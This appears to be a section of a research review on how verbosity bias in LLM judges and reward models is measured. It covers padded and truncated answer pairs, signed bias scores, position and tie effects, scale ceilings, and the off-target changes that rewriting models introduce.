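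A reward model that is accurate on ordinary pairs can still be swayed by length. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B were about equally accurate before the rewriting, but the former reversed more than twice as many correct verdicts. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so random variation cannot explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues attribute the Skywork models' resistance to larger and more carefully selected training data.

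For prompted judges, some reversals could still be random. To check this, the researchers also counted verdicts that changed from wrong to correct, but they report these counts only for all biases combined. Claude-3.7-Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from correct to wrong and 291 from wrong to correct, so its low reversal rate for length may include many changes that have little to do with bias. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 from correct to wrong and 118 from wrong to correct, a clear shift toward wrong verdicts.

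A quality gap between two answers can hide a judge's verbosity bias, so another method starts with two equally good answers. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had one language model write two summaries of the same document with the same content. Two people checked 100 of these pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. The researchers then appended redundant text to one summary and measured how much more often the judge chose it. The judges were five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, run at temperature 0 to remove randomness. When giving a direct verdict, they chose the padded summary 4 to 11 percentage points more often. All five shifted toward the padded summary, a pattern that a robustness rate would not have shown.

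Scoring can detect shifts too small to change a verdict. Xu and colleagues had a language model add a few explanatory or transitional phrases to answers from nine benchmarks, 500 questions from each, and asked judges to score the answers from 1 to 10. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the added phrases raised the average score by 0.16 points. The increase ranged from 0.04 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 0.32 on GPQA, which has very hard science questions. The standard error for each benchmark is about 0.07, so the increase on GSM8K could easily be zero, while the one on GPQA is clearly real. Perhaps a judge relies more on wordiness when it cannot easily check an answer, but results from one judge are weak evidence for this.

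Each answer in the experiment also has a negative version, meant to lower the score while keeping the same facts and logic. The negative versions for verbosity lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on every benchmark, by an average of 0.60 points. The experiment thus found both a small reward and a much larger penalty for changes it labels as verbosity. Testing only one of the two versions would have led to a quite different conclusion about the judge.

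### Whether reasoning before the verdict helps

Jayarao and colleagues tested Qwen 3 4B with and without its thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This comparison gives the most direct evidence on the effect of reasoning, because the model is the same in both cases. The table shows the share of verdicts that stayed the same after each kind of change.

| Category | Change | Thinking off | Thinking on |
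|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Hard | worse answer padded | 59.5% | 71.9% |
| Chat Hard | irrelevant sentence about an assistant | 84.1% | 89.1% |
| Reasoning | worse answer padded | 88.3% | 95.1% |
| Reasoning | irrelevant sentence about an assistant | 84.4% | 96.6% |

Averaged over the two categories, thinking raised the figure for padding from 73.9% to 83.5%. Jayarao and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking makes a judge less biased. But the average for the irrelevant sentence rose by almost as much, from 84.3% to 92.8%, so much of the improvement may come from thinking making the judge steadier in general. In Chat Hard, thinking helped more against padding than against the irrelevant sentence, which suggests some specific protection against length, but in Reasoning the reverse was true. Even with thinking on, the judge changed more than a quarter of its Chat Hard verdicts after the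 padding.

Comparisons between different models are less consistent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning reduces bias, citing Claude-3.7-Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini as examples. This holds for their biases taken together, but not for length alone. Kimi-K2-Instruct, which they do not class as a reasoning model, reversed 13.0% of its correct verdicts, against 22.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 30.5% for o4-mini. With about 250 originally correct verdicts per judge, these differences are too large to attribute to chance. However, the models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the comparison does not show that reasoning made o4-mini more susceptible.

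Xu and colleagues tested prompts with and without reasoning before the score. Across all the biases they studied, judges penalized unfavorable changes much more than they rewarded favorable ones, and this imbalance appeared with both kinds of prompt.

The kind of reasoning a judge must do may matter more than whether it reasons at all. Tapwal and colleagues compared direct verdicts with two more structured procedures. In the first, the judge evaluates the summaries for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency and then decides. In the second, it must write notes on the same four criteria, each supported by a quotation, before it gives any score or verdict, and it must base its scores on those notes alone.

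| Procedure | Rise in verdicts for the padded summary, in percentage points | Share of all movement that favored the padded summary |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4 to 11 | 35–70% |
| Evaluation by criteria | 9 to 14 | 90–97% |
| Notes with quotations first | 0 to 2 | 0–18% |

The last column divides the increase in verdicts for the padded summary by the sum of all increases, including those for the other summary and for ties. A high percentage means that verdicts moved in one direction, even if only a few moved.

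Judges were more susceptible to padding when they evaluated by criteria, even though conciseness was one of the criteria and should have counted against the padding. They may have scored the extra text as completeness. The procedure may also have involved less reasoning than its description implies, because the printed prompt puts the verdict before the explanation. The judge could therefore base its verdict on a general impression and then find criteria to justify it.

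Writing notes first nearly eliminated the effect of padding, partly because it led the judges to call a tie on 82% to 94% of the pairs even before the padding was added. Judges giving direct verdicts never called one. A tie is the right verdict for summaries with the same content, but a judge that calls so many ties may also miss small, real differences. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and give no confidence intervals, so writing notes first is a promising remedy for small judges that is not yet established.

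## Scoring the verdicts and checking them against fuller answers

A count of changed verdicts does not show which way they moved, so a measure of verbosity bias also has to record which answer the judge chose. A second set of pairs in which the longer answer is better also helps, because a judge that does not favor padding should still choose the longer answer there. Soumik records the judges' choices and includes such a set. The experiment ran between April and June 2025 with five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, GPT-4o from OpenAI and Llama 3.3-70B from Meta.

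### Expansion pairs and truncation pairs

The 50 expansion pairs test how judges respond to padding, with ten questions each on mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and following instructions. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer and then an expansion meant to add detail and elaboration but no new facts. The base answers average 64 words and the expansions 178, about 2.8 times as many. Soumik describes the added text as mostly filler, so the expected verdict is a tie.

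Some expansions may add information all the same. Two people rated the dataset's formatting pairs, but Soumik describes no such check of the expansions.

In the 25 truncation pairs, by contrast, the longer answer should win because it contains everything in the shorter one and more. A script creates the shorter answer by cutting a thorough one, 485 words long on average, at a sentence boundary to about 40% of its length. No language model rewrites the text, so the remaining wording stays the same. However, the cut answer may end abruptly, and a judge could reject it for that reason rather than for the missing content.

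Soumik sets out what three kinds of judge would do with the two sets:

| The judge responds to | Expansion pairs | Truncation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| length only | prefers the longer answer | nearly always chooses the complete answer |
| quality | calls a tie or prefers the shorter answer | nearly always chooses the complete answer |
| neither | no preference | chooses the complete answer about half the time |

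The first two rows have the same entry for truncation. A judge that counted words and read nothing would choose the complete answer every time, so truncation pairs cannot by themselves separate a taste for length from a taste for quality. What they can do is expose a judge that responds to neither. Without them, a judge that picked at random would look admirably unbiased on the expansion pairs. (The "half the time" assumes that an indifferent judge guesses. If it called ties instead, it would almost never choose the complete answer.)

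### The signed bias score

For the expansion pairs, Soumik reports a signed bias score, the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one:

b = (verdicts for the longer answer − verdicts for the shorter answer) / all verdicts.

A score of +1 means the judge always chose the longer answer, and −1 means it always chose the shorter one. Ties count only in the denominator. With 50 pairs, each verdict for the longer answer adds 0.02 to the score, and each verdict for the shorter one subtracts 0.02. The intervals in the table are rough and assume no ties; ties would narrow them.

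| Judge, 2025 | Signed bias score | Net verdicts for the longer answer | Rough 95% interval | Truncation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +22 | +0.19 to +0.69 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +20 | +0.15 to +0.65 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +12 | −0.03 to +0.51 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −2 | −0.32 to +0.24 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −6 | −0.40 to +0.16 | 1.00 |

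Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favored the longer answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash probably did. Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise answers. Claude's score of −0.12 means that it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one in 50 verdicts, but the score doesn't show how many verdicts were ties. If there were no ties, Claude chose the shorter answer 28 times and the longer one 22 times, a split that a fair coin would often produce. If there were 44 ties and Claude chose the shorter answer in the other six pairs, the evidence for a preference would be stronger.

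The scores also depend on the prompt. The scores in the table come from a minimal prompt that asks for a verdict with reasons. Soumik also tried a prompt that requires step-by-step analysis before the verdict, and a combined prompt that adds scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Soumik ran the combined prompt twice, once with the answers in each order, and counted the result as a tie if the verdicts disagreed.

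| Judge | Minimal prompt | Step-by-step analysis | Combined prompt, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

All five scores are positive under both of the more elaborate prompts. When GPT-4o had to analyze the answers first, it went from a net two verdicts for the shorter answer to a net 13 for the longer one. Step-by-step analysis did not lower any judge's score. Soumik suggests that the elaborate prompts make a longer answer seem more thorough. The five criteria fit that explanation, since extra text can count toward completeness and depth, and none of the criteria rewards concision. Tapwal and colleagues found a similar effect with summaries, in that small judges became more susceptible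 to padding when they evaluated by criteria.

Soumik concludes that verbosity bias differs between families of judges. That holds for the minimal prompt, but the difference in the direction of the bias may be due to the prompt as much as to the judge.

### What the complete answers add

Soumik argues that length alone cannot explain the judges' preferences on the expansion pairs, because every judge did well on the truncation pairs. But a judge that always chose the longer answer would also do well on the truncation pairs. Comparing how often each judge chose the longer answer in the two sets gives a better argument. The length ratio is nearly the same in both, 2.8 for expansion and 2.7 for truncation, so a judge that responded only to relative length should choose the longer answer equally often.

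A judge with a signed score of b chose the longer answer in at most (1 + b)/2 of the pairs, but the exact share depends on the number of ties, which is unknown. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer answer in at most 70% of the expansion pairs and in all 25 truncation pairs. GPT-4o did so in at most 48% of the expansion pairs and in 96% of the truncation pairs. The content of the extra text clearly mattered to these two judges' verdicts. Llama's figures are at most 72% for expansion and 88% for truncation. Chance could explain a gap of that size, so a noisy preference for length alone could account for Llama's results.

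This comparison has two limitations. The truncation pairs differ by about 300 words on average and the expansion pairs by 114, and a judge might respond to the number of extra words instead of the ratio. The two sets also use different answers.

A cleaner design would vary length and completeness separately. An experimenter could pad the truncated version of each answer until it was as long as the complete one. A judge that responded only to length would then have no basis for choosing, while one that assessed content would still prefer the complete answer. Padding the truncated version until it was longer than the complete one would set length against quality, as Zhou and colleagues did by lengthening the worse answer and shortening the better one.

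The truncation pairs are also too easy to be useful for ranking judges. Three of the five judges got all 25 right with the minimal prompt, and a perfect score on 25 pairs is compatible with a true accuracy of about 87%.

### A scoring error that reversed the sign

An earlier version of Soumik's analysis concluded instead that all five judges preferred concise answers, because it mistakenly scored an answer's slot, A or B, as if it showed which answer was longer. The longer answer was in slot A in 34 of the 50 pairs and in slot B in the other 16.

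The effect is easiest to see with a judge that always chooses the longer answer. Its true score is +1. Suppose the scorer assumes that slot B always holds the longer answer. The judge's 34 choices of slot A then count as votes for the shorter answer, and only its 16 choices of slot B count as votes for the longer one:

(16 − 34) / 50 = −0.36.

This mistake would make the most extreme verbosity bias possible look like a moderate preference for brevity. More generally, if a judge's preference for length is the same in both slots, the mistake multiplies its true score by −0.36, so a true score of +0.44 would come out at about −0.16.

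Soumik corrected the error by mapping each verdict back to the answer that was actually longer, and the scores above are the corrected ones. A few sentences in the paper still state the old conclusion. One of them, among the four main claims at the start of the results, describes a negative bias on the expansion pairs "across all models". The abstract and the verbosity section give the corrected result.

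The correction does not remove the imbalance between the slots. Slot A usually holds the longer answer, so a judge that ignored both answers and always chose slot A would get a corrected score of +0.36. It would also get a perfect score on the truncation pairs, where slot A always holds the complete answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the minimal prompt got almost the same results, +0.40 and 1.00.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with the combined prompt rule out this explanation for that model. A judge that always chose slot A would pick a different answer when the order was swapped, so every verdict would become a tie, and its signed score and truncation accuracy would both be zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a signed score of +0.32 and a truncation accuracy of 0.88.

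Two very small judges in *JudgeProfile* (2026), Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, had slot preferences this strong, choosing slot B about 80% of the time even after the answers swapped places. A judge that chose slot B this often and ignored length would have an expected score of −0.22 on Soumik's expansion pairs, which a reader could mistake for a bias against padding.

The 16 pairs also pose a problem because, as Soumik explains, the expansion sometimes came out shorter than the base answer. In such a pair the longer text is the original, so a judge that chooses it has preferred the longer answer but not a padded one. Since Soumik has published every verdict, anyone could score the 34 pairs with a real expansion separately, which would better measure the response to padding.

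Faults in generated test data can produce results that look solid. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of Turkish and English answers in which an output limit meant for the judge was also applied to the models writing the false answers. The limit cut one model's false answers to a few words, and these faulty items produced a statistically robust cross-lingual effect of 32 points. Significance tests did not reveal the fault because it was as consistent as a real effect would have been. Comparing the lengths of the two answers in every pair before calling the judge takes a few lines of code and would catch both this fault and Soumik's 16 reversed pairs.

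### Noise, answer order and ties

Random changes of verdict lower a robustness rate even if padding has no effect. In the signed score they tend to cancel, because some favor the longer answer and some the shorter, which pulls the score towards zero. The signed score has this advantage only when the noise favors neither length.

One way to measure a judge's noise is to give it the same answer twice under two labels, so that any verdict other than a tie is a mistake. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, name such a verdict after the small current that a light sensor produces in the dark. They tested two Qwen models, with 32 and 35 billion parameters, on 102 items from RewardBench 2 under a neutral and a strict prompt. Neither judge preferred one copy in any of the 102 comparisons under either prompt, so the true error rate is probably below 3%. A third judge,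 gpt-oss-120b, chose a winner twice under the neutral prompt.

Soumik ran the same kind of check on 50 pairs of identical answers and found position bias of at most 0.04 for all five judges. This is again a signed score, so ten choices of slot A and ten of slot B would cancel to zero. Usami and colleagues count every verdict that is not a tie, which is a safer measure of noise. They also advise against pooling results from ordinary and blank answers. Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers but chose a winner in all 80 comparisons of blank ones. Pooling them would give a false-preference rate of 67%, although the rate for ordinary answers was zero.

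Passing the identical-answer check is weak evidence, because the judge only has to detect that two texts match. In an exploratory test, Usami and colleagues built 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same number of listed requirements. They gave each pair to the judge in both orders.

| Judge | Same answer wins in both orders | Same slot wins in both orders | One win and one tie | Tie in both orders |
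|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

All three judges called a tie on every pair of identical ordinary answers. When the wording differed, the two smaller judges never called a tie in both orders, and Llama-3.1-8B chose according to the answers' positions. A padded answer always differs in wording from the original, so these figures better reflect the noise in a padding experiment than the results for identical copies do.

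Reversing the order of equally good answers showed that nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's preferences depended on the answers' positions, while Qwen2.5-14B preferred the same answer in both orders for 27 pairs. With only one order, both models would have seemed to have firm preferences. If the answers had differed in length, only Qwen2.5-14B's 27 consistent pairs could have counted as evidence of a preference for length.

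Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal a judge's preference for an answer's position, because a stable preference affects each repetition the same way. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when it judged the same MT-Bench pairs again, with a reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when the answers swapped places, its verdict changed on 18.9% of the pairs.

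Experimenters who run both orders have to combine the two verdicts, and Soumik records a tie whenever the verdicts disagree. On 400 MT-Bench pairs with human ratings, this rule raised ties from 12 to 54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 14 to 83 for GPT-4o. These judges had shown almost no position bias with identical answers, yet at least a tenth of their verdicts on real pairs changed with the order.

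The rule can make a judge look better or worse, depending on the test. Each pair in the LLMBar benchmark has one clearly better answer and one worse answer with superficially appealing features. A tie is therefore never right, and the rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. In a padding experiment where a tie is the correct verdict, the rule turns disagreements into correct verdicts and so overstates the judge's accuracy.

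The alternative is to average the two orders. If the longer answer wins in one order and ties in the other, averaging gives +0.5 where Soumik's rule gives 0. Qwen2.5-32B produced this mixed pattern in 21 of 60 pairs, so for a judge like it, the choice of rule could determine whether a weak bias is visible. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, averages both orders and then subtracts how often human raters preferred the longer answer. It reports judges' results separately for pairs that the human raters called a tie. Subtracting the human rate allows for longer answers that deserve to win, but it also removes any bias the raters share with the judge.

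Ties affect the signed score even when order plays no part. A score of +0.20 can mean 60 verdicts for the longer answer and 40 for the shorter, or 20 for the longer and 80 ties. The second judge usually declares a tie, but picks the longer answer whenever it doesn't. A prompt can also push the score towards zero by encouraging ties. With the strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B in the exploratory test stopped choosing between answers of equal quality, but it also chose the better answer in only 50% of pairs with a small difference in quality, down from 94%. On the RewardBench 2 items, the strict prompt lowered its rate of correct choices from 82.4% to 58.8%. Judged by signed scores alone, that prompt would look like a success. Reporting the numbers of wins, losses and ties next to the score avoids this problem.

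### Scales with a top and a bottom

Judges that give scores avoid the problem of ties, but a judge using a scale from 1 to 10 cannot raise an answer above 10, however strongly it favors padding. This limit matters most when an experimenter compares the effect of padding in two groups, for example to see whether padding helps weak answers more than strong ones.

In the following invented example, padding raises the judge's underlying opinion of every answer by 1.5 points.

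| Answers | Opinion before padding | Opinion after padding | Score before | Score after | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak | 5.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 | +1.5 |
| strong | 9.2 | 10.7 | 9.2 | 10.0 | +0.8 |

The scale created the whole 0.7-point difference between the two effects, so the difference is not evidence that the judge is more easily misled by weak answers. Collecting more answers would make the estimate more precise without removing this error.

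Rounding scores to whole numbers can also create combined effects between attributes. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a study of how several attributes combine in a language model's responses, simulated data in which the attributes simply added up, then rounded the results to a limited answer scale. In 19 of 20 settings, the test for combined effects came back positive more often than the expected 5%. The rounded answers did contain such effects, but the underlying scores did not.

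The phrases that Xu and colleagues added raised scores more on very hard science questions than on school mathematics. The scale's upper limit may explain part of this difference. If answers to the easier questions already scored near the maximum of 10, their scores had little room to rise. The same limit could help explain why positive edits had a smaller effect than negative ones. The share of original answers with the top score would show how much the limit could have affected these results.

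A judge that rarely gives the lowest score can change the measured effects. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of whether chatbots encourage users to form one-sided emotional attachments, scored the same responses with two judges. One gave the control conversations an average score of 0.289, while the other rarely gave a 0 and averaged 1.207. The study calculates each effect by subtracting the score under the control condition from the score under the test condition, so the second judge's higher control scores shrank some effects and reversed others. The two judges still ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.98 between the rankings.

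A Tobit model is one method for handling scores that pile up at a limit. It treats a top score as "at least this high" and estimates the effect on the underlying opinion. *The As-If Machine* (2026) applied one to a survey of people's attitudes. The model gave larger effects than ordinary averages did where the treatment raised the share of people at the top of the scale by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the same effects where that share hardly changed. The method relies on assumptions about unobserved opinions, so a researcher should report the ordinary averages too.

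Shares of verdicts are also bounded, so a comparison between judges can depend on the scale used. Suppose padding raises one judge's rate of choosing the longer answer from 50% to 70%, and another's from 90% to 97%. The first judge moved more in percentage points, by 20 against 7. The second moved more in log-odds (the logarithm of the share for divided by the share against), by 1.28 against 0.85. Neither scale is the correct one, but a claim that one judge is more sensitive than another is safer if it holds on both. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) makes this check when it compares a model's gain on a benchmark with its gain on real data. The benchmark gain was larger on all three scales tested, but the share of it that did not carry over to the real data ranged from 60% to 80%, depending on the scale.

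### Why another study found almost no verbosity bias

The 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*, all with near-zero verbosity bias, include all five of Soumik's. The two sets of results look irreconcilable:

| Judge | Signed bias score, Soumik's expansion pairs | Verbosity bias in *Reliability without Validity* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
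| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

As a second measure, *Reliability without Validity* correlates the judge's verdict on each MT-Bench pair with the difference in length between the two answers (A minus B). A correlation of 1 would mean that the verdicts follow the length difference perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they have no linear relation to it.

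The different units do not explain the gap. The correlation would equal the signed bias score if every pair had the same difference in length, the longer answer appeared in each slot half the time, and the judge had no slot preference and called no ties. Under those conditions, Llama's score of +0.44 would be a correlation of 0.44.

The choice of pairs could explain much more. *Reliability without Validity* uses unpadded MT-Bench answers from different chatbots, which differ in correctness and relevance as well as length. As in CALM, a gap in quality can therefore hide a mild preference for length. Soumik's pairs are meant to have equal content, so even a mild preference can decide the verdict. Natural pairs may also include long answers that ramble, and verdicts against those would offset verdicts for long answers that are thorough. Finally, a correlation measures a linear relationship,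 so if a judge preferred somewhat longer answers but disliked much longer ones, the two effects could cancel out.

The prompts differ too, and *Reliability without Validity* turned off or limited the judges' reasoning where possible. In Soumik's experiment, changing only the prompt moved GPT-4o's score by about 0.3.

Even so, the correlations are surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically move a correlation about 0.02 away from its true value. All 21 values lie between 0 and 0.011, closer to zero and to one another than one would expect even if no judge had any bias. Even an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation if the longer answers in the collection are more often the better ones. Some detail of the calculation may therefore have pushed the values towards zero. For example, the researchers may have mismatched lengths and verdicts when they combined the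 two orders. A reversed pair has the opposite difference in length, so the two orders would cancel out. The researchers plan to release the individual verdicts, and recalculating the correlations from those would show whether the calculation was at fault.

Until someone does that, Soumik's result is the better evidence on padding because it comes from pairs designed to isolate padding, even though there are only 50. The low correlations only weakly support the study's recommendation that people who validate judges stop giving verbosity bias prominence when judges get standard pairwise instructions.

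### Whether stronger judges are less biased

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested padding on eight judges of differing ability. Four are Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four are successive releases of the commercial model MiniMax M2. The researchers padded answers from LLMBar with one fixed string of generic, harmless text. This avoids the new facts or style changes that a rewriter could introduce, but the text is unrelated to the question, so the experiment tests only resistance to obvious padding.

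| Measure on LLMBar | Qwen3-1.7B | MiniMax M2 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity bias with the padding string | 0.547 | about 0.13 |
| Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed | 32.0% | 11.7–14.7% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger judges are less biased but still show some bias. The improvement is large, though part of it may have little to do with length. Qwen3-1.7B chose the better answer in only 46.3% of the LLMBar pairs, no better than guessing. A judge that cannot identify the better answer can easily change its verdict when anything about the answers changes, and this one changed nearly a third of its verdicts when only the order of the answers changed. The comparison also spans two model families, which differ in more than ability.

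Upgrading to a larger or newer model does not always improve accuracy either. Across four datasets, the only reliable gains between neighboring models were from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B, on two of the datasets. No MiniMax release differed reliably from the one before it. *JudgeProfile* similarly found that accuracy stopped rising with size. Qwen3.5-27B agreed with the reference labels on 70.8% of pairs, compared with 69.1% for a 397-billion-parameter model from the same series.

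Soumik's bias scores do not follow model ability either. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher score than Gemini 2.5 Flash under the minimal prompt, although the difference was only eight net verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest bias score of the five judges and the lowest agreement with human raters on MT-Bench, 58.0%. The combined prompt raised its agreement to 69.5%, the largest gain of any judge, and its bias score from −0.12 to +0.14. The human raters may themselves have favored longer answers. If so, a judge's agreement with them could rise partly because it came to share that preference.

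## What the rewriting model changes besides length

When a language model writes the longer answer, a padding test depends on the model following an instruction such as "add no new information". Models follow such instructions only in part. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave language models essays collected in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, along with expert feedback on each essay. They asked for grammar edits alone, but the models still changed the essays' meaning significantly. Soumik's expansions nearly tripled the length of an answer, which gives a model far more room to change the meaning than a grammar edit does.

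An off-target change is any change the rewriting model makes other than the one the experimenter requested. When a judge compares an original answer with a lengthened rewrite, only the rewrite contains off-target changes, so the experimenter will count their effect as an effect of length.

| Off-target change | Example | Effect on the verbosity estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Surface polish | corrected typos, smoother sentences, new bullet points | raises it if the judge rewards polish |
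| More confident tone | "may cause" becomes "causes" | raises it |
| More hesitant tone | "causes" becomes "may cause" | lowers it |
| Added information | a further reason, example or check | raises it |
| Lost information or a new error | a missing condition, a wrong number | lowers it |
| Resemblance to the judge's own style | the judge's usual words and phrases | probably raises it |

These directions hold when an experiment lengthens answers and reverse when it shortens them, because the off-target changes are then in the short version. Suppose a judge gives no credit for length but adds 0.3 points for polish, and the rewriter polishes every answer it rewrites. The score rises by 0.3 whether the rewriter lengthens a short answer or shortens a long one, so the judge appears to favor length in the first case and brevity in the second.

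### Polish and formatting

Rewriting models polish text without being asked. Reber and colleagues, for example, found that GPT-4o corrected typos when they had asked it for a different change. It is less clear how much this polishing affects judges' evaluations.

The best evidence comes from *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models as reviewers of research papers. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, in several styles while keeping its scientific content and approximate length. One version was meant to sound like a native English speaker, with a more varied vocabulary and more set phrases, and another like a non-native speaker. Six models then reviewed each version separately and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 10.

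Five of the six reviewers gave the native-sounding version the higher rating more often, by at most 1.3 to 1, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The rewrites were strong enough to affect a judge, since GPT-5.5 preferred the native-sounding version by 6.8 to 1 when the researchers told it to give substantial weight to linguistic style. Under the ordinary instructions, four of the six reviewers gave that version the higher clarity score significantly more often. A judge that scores clarity separately may therefore be more susceptible to polish than one that gives only an overall verdict. Because both versions were grammatical, the experiment does not show how much an answer gains when a rewriter fixes typos or broken sentences.

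Formatting is harder to correct for, because its effect can depend on length. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* measured how often three judges preferred an answer with a bullet mark in front of it to the same answer without one. With answers of one or two words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the bulleted version 24% of the time in English and 43% in Turkish. With Turkish answers of 16 words or more, it did so 81% of the time. GLM-5.2 chose the bulleted version less often as answers got longer, falling from about 90% to 65%. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, because a different model wrote the long answers and the judges always saw the two formats in the same order. But an experimenter can't safely measure the effect of bullets on short answers and subtract it from a result on long ones.

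### Tone and certainty

A rewriter can keep every fact in an answer and still change how sure the answer sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call this certainty distortion. They asked five models to paraphrase 397 one-sentence scientific findings. GPT-5.4-mini compared each paraphrase with its source, in both orders, and judged which sounded more certain. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases differed in certainty from their source. When the models rewrote the findings as a newspaper journalist would, the range was 44.3% to 75.3%. In one paraphrase from a set of radiology reports, the description of a heart changed from "appears top normal in size" to "a normal size".

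Most of the models raised the certainty of claims more often than they lowered it, typically by 1.5 or 2 to 1. But GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3-70B raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific findings, and Llama more often lowered the certainty of radiology sentences than raised it. Switching to a different rewriting model could therefore change the direction of this error as well as its size.

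The direction of the shifts is better established than their rates, which include slight shifts. Counting only the shifts that GPT-5.4-mini labeled clear lowers the range for the newspaper task to between 4.3% and 15.6%, although four of the five models still strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. GPT-5.4-mini also probably detects some shifts that aren't there, since in a preliminary test with a similar prompt it found one in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain. Human judgments aren't a firm standard either, because agreement among 129 annotators was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini was closer to their average judgment than a typical annotator was.

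Judges respond to this kind of change. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hesitant version of each paper. The table shows how the six reviewers rated the two versions. The remaining papers in each row received the same rating for both.

| Reviewer | Confident version rated higher | Hesitant version rated higher | Average, original | Average, confident | Average, hesitant |
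|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 52% | 9% | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL (235B) | 36% | 10% | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |

All six reviewers significantly preferred the confident version, by ratios ranging from 1.3:1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7:1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also scored it higher on soundness, significance and evidence, although both versions had the same evidence.

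Together, the two studies suggest that a lengthened answer could score higher just because it sounds more confident. This is an inference, since neither study asked a model to lengthen anything or had a judge compare chatbot answers. If it is right, a judge whose scores don't depend on length would look biased toward longer answers whenever the rewriter also changed "may" to "is".

The gain is probably much smaller than 7 to 1 suggests. The original papers contained 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hesitant versions 13.6, so most of the contrast comes from the hedging added to the hesitant versions. The confident versions scored significantly higher than the originals with only two reviewers, by 0.07 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.12 for Gemma 3. But 0.12 is close to the 0.16 points that Xu and colleagues measured when a model added a few explanatory phrases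 to an answer. The judges and texts were different, but a change in tone might account for much of a verbosity effect that small. An answer that hedges heavily to begin with has more to gain from a more confident tone.

Lengthening a text may also make it sound less certain. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain, presumably because hedges are easy to cut. A rewriter told to write more has no reason to cut hedges and may add some. Length was not the whole explanation, because several models still made about half of their newspaper rewrites more certain when the length changed by at most one word.

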